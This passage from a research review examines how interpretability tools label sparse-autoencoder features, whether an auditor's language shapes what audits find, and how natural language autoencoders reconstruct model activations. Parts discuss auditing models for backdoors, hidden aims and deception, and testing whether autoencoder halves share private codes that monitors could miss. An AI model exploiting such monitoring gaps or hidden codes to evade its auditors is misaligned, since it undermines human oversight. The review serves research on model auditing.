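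Most of these features are easy to relabel, for example as "the letters *coff*" or "the word *exposure* in any sense". Their original labels are failures of the labelling tool and do not suggest that the model has concepts people lack. The climate-change feature is harder to relabel because it fires on nearly every token, and no topic is that broad. Ronge and colleagues also found a coffee feature that matched its label, firing on coffee in English, German and Japanese. They present selected examples, so their results do not show how common bad labels are.

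A more precise language for labels might prevent some of these mistakes. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a small set of building blocks for wording and meaning, which a labeller can combine and restrict to certain contexts. These labels were as accurate as ordinary sentences, but shorter and more consistent. However, people chose the building blocks, and a pattern that does not fit them would still get a poor label.

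### Using the whole range of activity

An obvious remedy is to show the labeller weaker examples too. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and draws five from each. Only about 8 of the 20 examples for the coffee feature would then concern coffee, so a careful labeller would not write "coffee". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives labellers up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. It also tests each label on near misses, texts where a similar feature fires but the labelled one does not, which helps to catch labels that are too broad.

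Scoring needs the same change. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in 10,000. A random sample of text would probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" leaves out Los Angeles, but it would then get a perfect score because it correctly predicts that the feature never fires in the sample. In the paper's test, a language model reads the label and three texts, on which the feature has low, medium and high activity. It then ranks the texts by how active it expects the feature to be. Random guessing gives the right order one time in six.

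They applied this test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. They focused on dominant features, the quarter of each SAE's features that contribute most to its total activity. On average, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for dominant features and 64.1% for the others, so the labels are slightly worse for the features an auditor is likely to meet most often. In both groups, more than a third of the rankings were wrong. Even perfect labels might not eliminate these errors, because the model that ranks the texts can also make mistakes.

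Scores for individual labels are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. The scores of single features changed even though average scores hardly did. On three of the four measures, the ten best features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. An auditor therefore cannot safely use one round of scores to decide which labels to trust.

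### Several labels and tests of cause

If a feature responds to several things, it may need several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that gives each feature five labels. It takes 1,000 texts from the 1% of a collection on which the feature is most active, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. OpenAI's researchers had thought that one neuron, labelled "Personal experiences or opinions", might represent a single concept. PRISM also gave it labels about quantities and about words such as "a" and "an".

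The researchers scored each label by generating texts that fitted it and calculating how often the feature was more active on one of these than on an ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. But the best of five attempts has an advantage even if all five are bad. When the researchers gave neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all five of PRISM's labels was also 0.65, about the same as for the single labels. On SAE features, PRISM's best label did no better than the label from a method that writes only one.

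PRISM's score also does not measure how many of a feature's firings the five labels cover. The sample misses most of the activity of a neuron that responds to much of ordinary text, because that activity falls outside the top 1%. The researchers note that PRISM can find only concepts that language describes well. It might still work for a feature that fires on the refund messages, because the labeller could describe each kind of message separately if the sorting step put the different kinds in different groups.

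All of these tests compare a label with the inputs that activate a feature. A feature can also affect the model's output in a way that its label does not suggest. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the value of a neuron supposedly about years with its value from a prompt containing a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across such prompts, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

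Steering, in which researchers raise or lower a feature's activity, is a common test of this kind for SAE features. The result can depend on the steering strength. Ronge and colleagues strengthened a tennis feature while the model named its favourite sport, and the answer changed from baseball to soccer. When they doubled the steering strength, the model talked about tennis.

Even a successful causal test can miss some of what the coffee feature does. If suppressing the feature makes the model write less about coffee, the label seems correct, but nobody has checked the effect on the other 59% of tokens. Ronge and colleagues thought to try a sentence about a funeral because they had already seen the feature fire on "coffin". To find unexpected effects, an auditor would have to suppress the feature on a sample of everything that activates it and compare all the outputs.

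### Features that split or have holes

So far the feature has been fixed and only its label has been wrong, but the features an SAE learns also depend on its size. A small SAE may have one feature for punctuation marks. A larger one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the pressure to use few features at a time. To represent a comma with a general feature and a specific one, the SAE has to activate both, but it needs only the comma feature if that feature also includes the direction for punctuation.

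In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of the cases it appears to cover because more specific features fire on them instead. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. The SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A labeller would probably still call the general feature "female words", since people rarely think of categories like "female words except Lily". An auditor who then saw that feature inactive on a story about Lily might wrongly conclude that the model did not treat the name as female.

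Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Its features have a fixed order, and it must rebuild the activation several times, for example with the first 100 features, the first 1,000 and all 10,000. Apart from a minor extra term, training minimises the sum of the errors:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

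where *M* contains the numbers of features used. The first 100 features have to work without the later ones, so they tend to represent general properties and cannot leave gaps for specialised features to fill. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this design recovered the general features that an ordinary SAE had left with holes. It rebuilds activations slightly less accurately.

Absorption is probably not the only reason that features disappear when a description becomes more specific. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. Typically, 20% to 60% of the original features were no longer active, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Matryoshka SAEs showed the same trend, although their design reduces absorption. In the middle layers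 of one small model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, so the model may still have been using some of that information. The lost features' labels also scored slightly lower, which Bolik and colleagues consider weak evidence that current labels describe those features less well.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with a hierarchy built into its structure. Each general feature has a small SAE attached, whose specific features can be active only when the general one is. The researchers modeled this on the way people treat corgis and greyhounds as kinds of dog. The design rebuilt activations more accurately than an ordinary SAE. In one example, a feature for marriage has specific features for engagement and divorce. But the examples that most strongly activate the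 engagement feature include a proposed tie-up with the software company Oracle, so the hierarchy does not always follow human categories.

A tree also has an obvious place for some categories, such as corgis, but not for those that cut across its branches, such as animals of a certain size. An SAE of this kind might place a feature for verbless prices under "prices" and one for changes of tense under "verbs". Both labels could be accurate without showing the auditor that the two features lead to the same wrong refund advice.

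Zhang and Wang found a real pair of features with a similar relationship. In an SAE for a small language model, one feature fired mainly around "the" and the other around possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way. Zhang and Wang treat such pairs as a fault, because the SAE has split one direction between several features. But the pairs also suggest that an auditor could find categories no one has named yet by grouping features according to their effects on the model, then looking at the inputs that activate each group.

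### Whether labellers prefer basic-level words

People usually name things at the basic level ("dog" rather than "corgi"), and a labelling model may do the same. It would then label a feature that fires only on corgis as "dogs", which fits every example the model saw but is too broad. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens.

The nearest evidence concerns pictures. Sawyer and colleagues found that vision-language models used basic-level names more often than not when asked to be brief. Without that instruction, the models often wrote long descriptions, such as one of an Air Canada passenger plane, and showed no clear preference. A request for a short label might therefore push a labeller towards basic-level words. Feldhus and Kopf mention a related tendency of language models to write labels that are too general. They also ask, without answering, whether labellers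 favour simple concepts, such as city names, over relations, such as subject-verb agreement.

More detailed labels are not necessarily more accurate. In one layer, Ronge and colleagues found five features whose labels mentioned coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They chose a set of ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets.

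Researchers could measure a labeller's preference for basic-level words, such as "dogs", by using features whose exact range they know. They could give it examples from features that fire on one breed of dog, on all dogs or on all mammals, and count how often it writes "dogs" for each. Testing the labels on near misses would show whether the error matters in practice. For example, a test that included greyhounds would show that "dogs" is the wrong label for a corgi feature, because the feature would not fire on them.

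## Whether the auditor's language changes what an audit finds

A labeller that writes "dogs" for a corgi feature could have been more specific, because English has the word "corgi". For other features, the labeller's language may have no single word that fits, although another language has one. Linguists say that a language lexicalizes a category if it has an ordinary word for it. Nearly all published feature labels are in English, so they draw on the categories that English lexicalizes. An auditor working in another language might notice different things.

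### How languages divide the same things

Colour is the most thoroughly studied case. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 98 languages, 20 of them by interviewing speakers, and concluded that each had between two and eleven basic colour terms. English has eleven, but many languages use one term for both green and blue. Berlin and Kay also argued that languages gain terms in a roughly fixed order. However, most of their interviewees lived around San Francisco and also spoke English, which might have made the languages look more alike than they are.

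The World Color Survey was designed to test Berlin and Kay's ideas on better data. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, it covered 110 unwritten languages of small-scale societies and sampled an average of 24 speakers of each. The speakers named 330 colour chips one at a time. Much of the later research on colour words uses their answers.

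Names for household objects also vary between languages. Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, showed 60 common containers to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The English speakers mostly used seven names, the Spanish speakers fifteen and the Chinese speakers five. One Chinese word covered 40 of the 60 objects, which the English speakers divided among words such as "bottle", "jar" and "container". Yet when the same groups sorted the containers by similarity, their results correlated at about 0.9, so they largely agreed about which containers were alike even though they drew the boundaries between names differently. If this holds for features, auditors who speak different languages would see similar likenesses among a feature's examples but might write labels with different boundaries.

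A category in one language can also cut across the categories of another. English speakers put a cassette *in* its case and a ring *on* a finger. Korean speakers use the verb *kkita* for both, because both end in a tight fit, and use other verbs for putting an apple in a bowl or a cup on a table. *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean* (Choi, McDonough and colleagues, 1999) describes further differences. Dutch uses *op* for a cup on a table but *aan* for a picture on a wall, because the picture needs something to hold it up. Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has no general word for "in" and distinguishes containers that are wider than they are tall from those that are taller than wide.

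Choi and colleagues tested how early children learn such categories. They showed pairs of videos side by side to 20 children learning English and 10 learning Korean, all between 18 and 23 months old. In one pair, one video showed a person putting rings into a basket, and the other showed a person pushing them onto tapered poles. The English word "in" matches the basket video, and the Korean word *kkita* matches the poles video. The children watched each pair once without hearing the word, then twice more while a voice used it. Across four pairs, they looked at the matching video for 2.86 seconds and the other for 2.54 seconds before they heard the word. When they heard it, the times were 2.96 and 2.16 seconds.

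The children had apparently begun to learn their language's category before most of them used the word for it. According to their parents, only 6 of the English learners and 2 of the Korean learners had ever said the word. But the effect was small and varied between pairs of videos. When the videos showed pegs, the Korean learners' preference for the matching video weakened after they heard *kkita*.

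### Why colour words vary only so much

Colour vocabularies differ, but they are far from arbitrary. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain this as a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. A language with a single colour word is simple but useless. A language with a word for every shade is accurate but hard to use. They propose that languages come close to minimising

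$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

Here *U* is the colour, *W* is the word, and *M* is what the speaker has in mind. *M* is a probability distribution over similar shades because people do not perceive or remember colours exactly. The first term, complexity, is how much information the word carries about *M*. The second, accuracy, is how much information it gives a listener about the colour. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

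An example with four equally common shades (light red, dark red, light green and dark green) shows how the formula separates good vocabularies from bad ones. In this example, a speaker thinking of one red gives it a probability of 60% and the other red 40%. The same goes for the greens, and the speaker never confuses red with green. Four possible vocabularies score as follows.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
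|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "green" | 1 | 1 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.03 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.03 |

"Light" and "dark" are as complex as "red" and "green" but give the listener almost no information. Compared with "red" and "green", a word for each shade doubles the complexity and adds only 0.03 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only when β is above about 34. Languages can reasonably have different numbers of words if their speakers value accuracy differently, but no such difference would justify using "light" and "dark" here.

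Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the best possible trade-offs for the 330 chips and compared them with American English and the 110 languages of the survey. All the languages came close to the optimum. For languages not used to fit the model, the average distance from it was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier account that measured complexity by counting colour terms. The real vocabularies also resembled the artificial optimal ones, with an average difference of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the earlier account.

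These results somewhat overstate how well the theory fits, because the researchers chose the value of β that suited each language best. They also had to estimate from the naming data how often people need to talk about each colour. Testing on left-out languages reduces the second problem. But adjusting one number per language gives little freedom to fit a map of 330 chips, so the close match in shape is good evidence that something constrains these vocabularies.

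The constraint depends on which colours speakers confuse. If people easily told light from dark but mixed up red and green, "light" and "dark" would be a more efficient pair of words than "red" and "green". Human languages can vary only within limits because their speakers have roughly the same eyes and so confuse roughly the same colours. A language model learns about colours from text, numbers and images, and the theory doesn't require it to treat the same colours as similar.

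The pressure to be efficient may also come from using words rather than from the human brain. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one told the other which colour it had seen. The networks developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, but this depended on their sending separate symbols, as people do with words. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) similarly attributes efficient colour vocabularies to learning a language from others combined with using it to communicate. A model's activations vary continuously, and its layers don't have to pass a colour on as a single symbol, so efficient colour words in its answers are only weak evidence that its internal features follow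 the same boundaries.

### Whether words change what people notice

An auditor's vocabulary could matter more if it affected perception. Russian has no everyday word for blue in general, so speakers choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed people a blue square above two others and asked which of the two matched it. Russian speakers answered faster when the two lower shades had different Russian names than when they shared a name, but English speakers had no such advantage.

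The Russian speakers lost the advantage when they had to rehearse a string of digits in their heads, but kept it when they had to remember a visual pattern. They may therefore have been silently naming the squares. That would mean having two words for blue helps speakers while they are deciding, but does not permanently change how blue looks to them.

Later researchers have questioned even this. Colours that are equally far apart in a standard colour space are not always equally easy to tell apart, so a faster response at a category boundary may have nothing to do with the names. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner (2011) could not reproduce a related effect at the boundary between green and blue. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) re-examined the Russian case in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* and concluded that any influence of the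 words is limited.

The dispute matters less for an audit than it might seem, because both groups could tell the blues apart and the difference was only a fraction of a second. An auditor with an afternoon to study a feature would not miss a distinction because of so short a delay. It matters more what an auditor spontaneously pays attention to, and the evidence on that comes from tight fit.

McDonough, Choi and Mandler (2003), in *Understanding spatial relations*, used looking times to test infants of 9 to 14 months and adults, without asking them to name anything. The infants and the Korean-speaking adults distinguished putting something into a tight container from putting it into a loose one, but the English-speaking adults did not. English speakers can tell a tight lid from a loose one if asked, but they did not treat the difference as what mattered in the scenes. An auditor who reads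 a feature's examples is in a similar position, because nobody has said which of the examples' many properties matters.

### A feature for tight fit

Suppose a model writes assembly instructions and leaves out a safety warning whenever two parts fit together tightly. One feature causes the omission, and it fires on every tight fit and nothing else. An auditor has descriptions of 200 scenes. English speakers would describe the scenes as follows.

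| Scenes | Described with "in" | Described with "on" | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tight fits | 60 | 40 | Always |
| 100 loose fits | 60 | 40 | Never |

If the auditor labels the feature "in", the label is right about the 60 tight fits described with "in" and the 40 loose fits described with "on", or 100 of the 200 scenes. The label "on" is also right about 100, the 40 tight fits described with "on" and the 60 loose fits described with "in". A label that covers both words predicts that the feature always fires, so it is right only about the 100 tight fits. All three labels do no better than chance, while "fits tightly" is right about all 200 scenes.

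English can therefore express the category, but the right phrase is hard to find. Of the feature's 20 strongest examples, about 12 would be described with "in" and 8 with "on", so a hurried labeller might write "placing one object in or on another". This label fits every example, and only a test on near misses, in this case loose fits, would show that it is too broad.

The label "fits tightly" is easy to check once somebody suggests it. If the auditor tests it on 20 scenes picked at random, a label no better than a coin toss would be right about all of them roughly once in a million attempts. A Korean-speaking auditor has an advantage in thinking of the label, because *kkita*, which describes a tight fit, is an everyday verb and would be one of the first descriptions to come to mind.

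The Korean word would still not be a perfect label. Korean uses separate verbs for putting clothing on the head, feet and trunk, even when the clothing is tight. If 10 of the 100 tight fits were hats and socks, *kkita* would not cover them and would correctly label 190 of the 200 scenes. A Korean speaker satisfied with 95% accuracy might stop there and overlook the missing warnings in instructions for a helmet liner. The English speaker who eventually thinks of "fits tightly" would have the better label.

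The example favours the tool view, because a short phrase can replace the missing word and a more careful labeller could find that phrase. It also shows why using words from other languages only partly tests the limit view. Tight fit is a human category, whether or not English has a verb for it, but the refund messages have no name in any language, so auditing in Korean would not help with them. Even if audits in different languages all found the same things, they could all still miss machine-only concepts.

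### How language models name colours

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.0, on the 330 colour chips. The models received each colour as red, green and blue values or, if they accepted images, as a coloured square, and chose a name from a list of English colour terms. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model divided the colours much as English speakers do, but many others did not, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Models often made fewer distinctions than English speakers do.

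Two of the models that matched English poorly produced colour vocabularies closer to those of some small languages in the World Color Survey. Few texts in those languages exist for a model to copy. Imel and Zaslavsky take this as a sign that models can have human-like colour categories even when they fail to reproduce English ones.

In one model tracked through training, the match with English improved only slightly while the model learned to predict text. Most of the improvement came later, when its developers trained it to follow instructions. That training may have changed how the model answers questions about colour more than how it represents colour, which is another reason not to infer its internal categories from its answers.

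The models also did worse when the researchers described the colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distances are closer to the differences people see. A system that shared human colour perception should do at least as well with CIELAB as with red-green-blue values. The models presumably do better with red-green-blue values because web pages are full of them.

A second experiment tested whether models tend towards efficient vocabularies even without English words. Imel and Zaslavsky gave a model a few colours with randomly assigned invented names, such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", and asked it to name all 330 colours. They used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round, and repeated this many times. People in similar chains gradually turn random vocabularies into orderly ones, and the four models tested did too. Their vocabularies came close to the efficient limit within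 about four rounds and became more like human languages in the process. Only Gemini matched the full range of human vocabularies, while the other three settled on systems with few distinctions.

The prompts never mentioned colour and described the numbers only as "features". Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models tend towards efficient categories and do not merely imitate their training data. But a model might still recognise the numbers as colours. When the researchers tried the same method with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini struggled when the circles were described by pairs of numbers, so they had to use pictures. They suggest that the internet contains plenty of text linking numbers to colours and probably none linking numbers to these circles. If so, some of the orderliness in the colour experiment may come from what people have written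 about colour.

Models can also switch between the categories of different languages. Imel and Zaslavsky cite a study by Marjieh and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 and several other models recovered both the English and the Russian colour vocabularies from colour codes. An auditor could therefore ask a labelling model to work in Russian and get separate words for light and dark blue. Imel and Zaslavsky tested only English and call for work on more languages.

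### Features that respond to several languages

A Korean label could help with an English-speaking user's model only if the model uses the same features for both languages, which it often does. For example, Ronge and colleagues' accurate coffee feature worked in three languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used the same features in all three languages, and separate features controlled the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave a word for "cold" in each language. Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

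This supports the convergence view, but only for ideas that are easy to translate, such as "small", which has a close equivalent in all three languages. The experiment doesn't show whether a model has one feature for everything Korean speakers call *kkita*, or whether that feature also fires when an English text mentions a tight lid.

Shared features may also be closer to some languages than to others. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would write if it stopped there. When Llama 3.1 70B was given the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, the lens showed the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" in earlier layers before the model wrote the French ones. This happened mostly with words that carry meaning, such as nouns, and more often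 in models trained on a narrower range of languages. In related work, Schut and two colleagues found that steering a model worked better with directions computed from English text than from text in the language it was using.

The logit lens cannot show that these models think in English, and therefore in English categories, because it can only return items from the model's vocabulary. Even if an activation represented tight fit exactly, the method would still have to display some word, perhaps "in" or "fit". A reader might then mistake the nearest English word for the concept itself, much as the labeller in the tight-fit example did.

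English text can nonetheless reveal faults that involve other languages. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe the model's activations, and the descriptions mentioned the unexpected language well before the answer began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and later found such examples. They measured the pattern in five transcripts by searching the descriptions for the names of languages. Counting references to tight fit in this way would require someone to think of that phrase first.

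### What the French translation test shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have come closest to testing the language of an audit, in a check they ran for another purpose. Because the two halves of an NLA learn together, they might develop a private code that people would misread. For example, a certain word order could come to carry information unrelated to the sentences' meaning. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the English descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and measured how well the second half could still rebuild the activations.

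All three changes lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences or removing their contradictions lowered FVE considerably more, as expected when information is removed. The researchers found little evidence of a private code. The test also shows that translation into French preserves most of what the rebuilding half uses, which would be hard to explain if it depended on peculiarities of English words.

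But the NLA wrote the descriptions in English, so their content was settled before translation. If it wrote "placing one object in or on another" for the tight-fit feature, a faithful French version would repeat the mistake, and FVE would hardly change. An auditor working in French from the start would have an NLA that wrote in French, which might mention different things. The first half of the NLA learned its style from another model's English summaries, so what it leaves out could also reflect what English summaries tend to omit.

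The reader in the test was also a language model that knows both languages, not a person looking for unwanted behaviour. It could recover the same activation from two descriptions that would make two auditors suspect different things. FVE is an average over many activations, so losing one rare distinction in translation would barely change it. If the distinction accounted for 0.1% of the variation, losing it completely would lower an FVE of 0.7 by at most 0.001, even though that distinction might be the only clue to a dangerous behaviour.

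French is also an easy test because it shares much of its vocabulary and many of its categories with English, and a translator can always use a phrase where a word is missing. Korean would be a harder test, but the translation would still start from what the English description contained.

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing audits of the same model in several languages. Such a comparison would need a behaviour that one language names and another does not, and repeated audits within each language. *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) notes that speakers of a single language differ clearly in how they name colours, and feature labels already vary with the prompt and the labelling model. If a Korean audit found something that an English one missed, this would be weak evidence of an effect of language unless the difference was larger than that between two English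 audits.

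## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

A French translation can keep everything in an English description of an activation and still lack whatever the English left out. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) offer a way to measure how much of the activation the text captures, because one half of each NLA has to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

### From an activation to text and back

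An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model auditors want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe an activation, which the researchers insert into the prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about the activation. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the end of the text into an estimate of the original activation.

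Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two copies together to bring the estimate close to the original. With **h** for the activation, *z* for the text and *R*(*z*) for the estimate, the loss is

$$L = E\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

They scale all activations to the same length beforehand, so only the directions matter. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the reconstructor's estimate comes. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the loss with what one would get by always guessing the average activation, **h̄**:

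$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{E\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0.7 may make the estimate seem closer to the original than it is, because the formula squares distances. At that value, the typical distance between the estimate and the original is √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between the average and the original.

Training works poorly when it starts from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train on summaries first. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there, as four or five features that help predict the next words. For a text that breaks off partway through the name of Korea's Joseon dynasty, Claude wrote that the name needs completing,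 that the text is a formal historical chronicle and that quoted dialogue will probably follow. The verbalizer learns to write such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This stage brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During this stage, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after training on the summaries, so training favors descriptions that stray from that style only if they improve reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

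### What the missing variance may contain

Some of the missing 20% to 40%, though not necessarily all of it, may be information that cannot be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models cannot express certain information in language, and give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other tools can detect it.

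But several ordinary causes would also lower the FVE. The descriptions are under 500 tokens long, which may be too short to mention everything. The verbalizer may not have learned to report everything it could, or the reconstructor may turn an accurate description into the wrong activation. Some of the variation in the activations may also make no difference to what the model does next.

FVE rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of training steps, so the published figures depend partly on when the researchers stopped training. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of training on 16 high-end chips raised the NLA's FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. FVE is also a poor guide to which NLA is more useful. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions revealed information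 the researchers knew was present.

The 60% to 80% that the text does recover is just as easy to misread. An activation depends on the text the model has read so far, so a description can help the reconstructor by repeating that text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. A reconstructor can therefore reach an FVE above 0.6 without any description of what the model is doing with its input.

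A full copy of the input might allow near-perfect reconstruction of the model's internal state. Counting such a copy as a description would then imply that words can capture almost everything in that state, but an auditor would learn nothing new from the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent full copying by using inputs longer than the descriptions can be, though they find that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences.

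FVE also covers only one layer at one position in the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word. For six of them, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer the NLA was trained on. When a description omits this kind of information, FVE does not count it as unexplained variance.

Their other results suggest that a model can fail to report something even when words for it exist. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, an author's native language or the period in which a book was written. They gave it either the document or NLA descriptions of its activations while reading the document, and worded the question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen guessed better from the descriptions. The NLA had put into words information that was evidently in Qwen's activations but missing from its answers when it was given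 the document. However, people already have names for all of these categories.

### Readable text and private codes

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without the summary stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, which means the reconstructor could use text that people couldn't read.

When nothing forces the text to be in English, any string will do as long as the two halves agree on what it means. The garbled text in these runs could therefore have stood for ordinary concepts such as "legal document" or "end of a list". A supporter of the limit view might instead read it as expressing concepts that only machines have. Nobody can tell from the text which reading is right, though the first is simpler.

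The summaries and the style penalty made the descriptions readable, but they also make NLAs less suitable for finding unfamiliar concepts. The verbalizer starts from the features Claude chose to mention, and the penalty discourages odd wording. If a model treated prices without verbs and misspelt surnames as alike, a description that grouped them would look strange beside those summaries, and it would have to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

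The paraphrase and French translation tests found little sign of a subtler danger, a private code hidden in readable text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also tested for this by giving one NLA's descriptions to another NLA's reconstructor. If the two halves of an NLA share a private code, an outside reconstructor should get less from the text. With descriptions from an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did at least as well as the NLA's own. With descriptions from one trained on Gemma-3-12B, it did worse in one version of the test and better in another. Some NLAs may therefore use private codes, but these do not seem to carry most of the content.

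### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction score shows that a description picks out the right activation, but does not show that it is right about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Someone could then replace the second part with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstruction.

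Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not the model's reasoning. Removing false claims that were close to the topic also hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if reconstruction depended on closeness to the topic rather than truth. If training penalized false claims, they should have become rarer, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

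Experiments that change the model's behaviour are a stronger reply. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word "rabbit" pointed to a state that affects the rhyme, but they argue that the intervention showed this and that the reconstruction score alone would not have.

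The two sides differ little in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they check by other means. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to separate out claims about what a state does and mark them as unverified until an intervention supports them. Their stronger objection is that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden aims and deliberate deception, which auditors most want to detect. NLAs have helped auditors find a planted aim, but in that case the researchers already knew what the aim was.

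The refund messages show another way a description can identify a state without being much use. An NLA describes one activation at a time. For one message it might mention two dates and a misspelt surname, and for another a price in a sentence without a verb. Both descriptions could be accurate and allow good reconstructions, but an auditor would not learn from them that the model treats the two messages alike, because neither description had to include what the activations share. Including it would improve the reconstruction only if the shared part of the activation were large enough to affect the score and the rest of the text did not already imply it.

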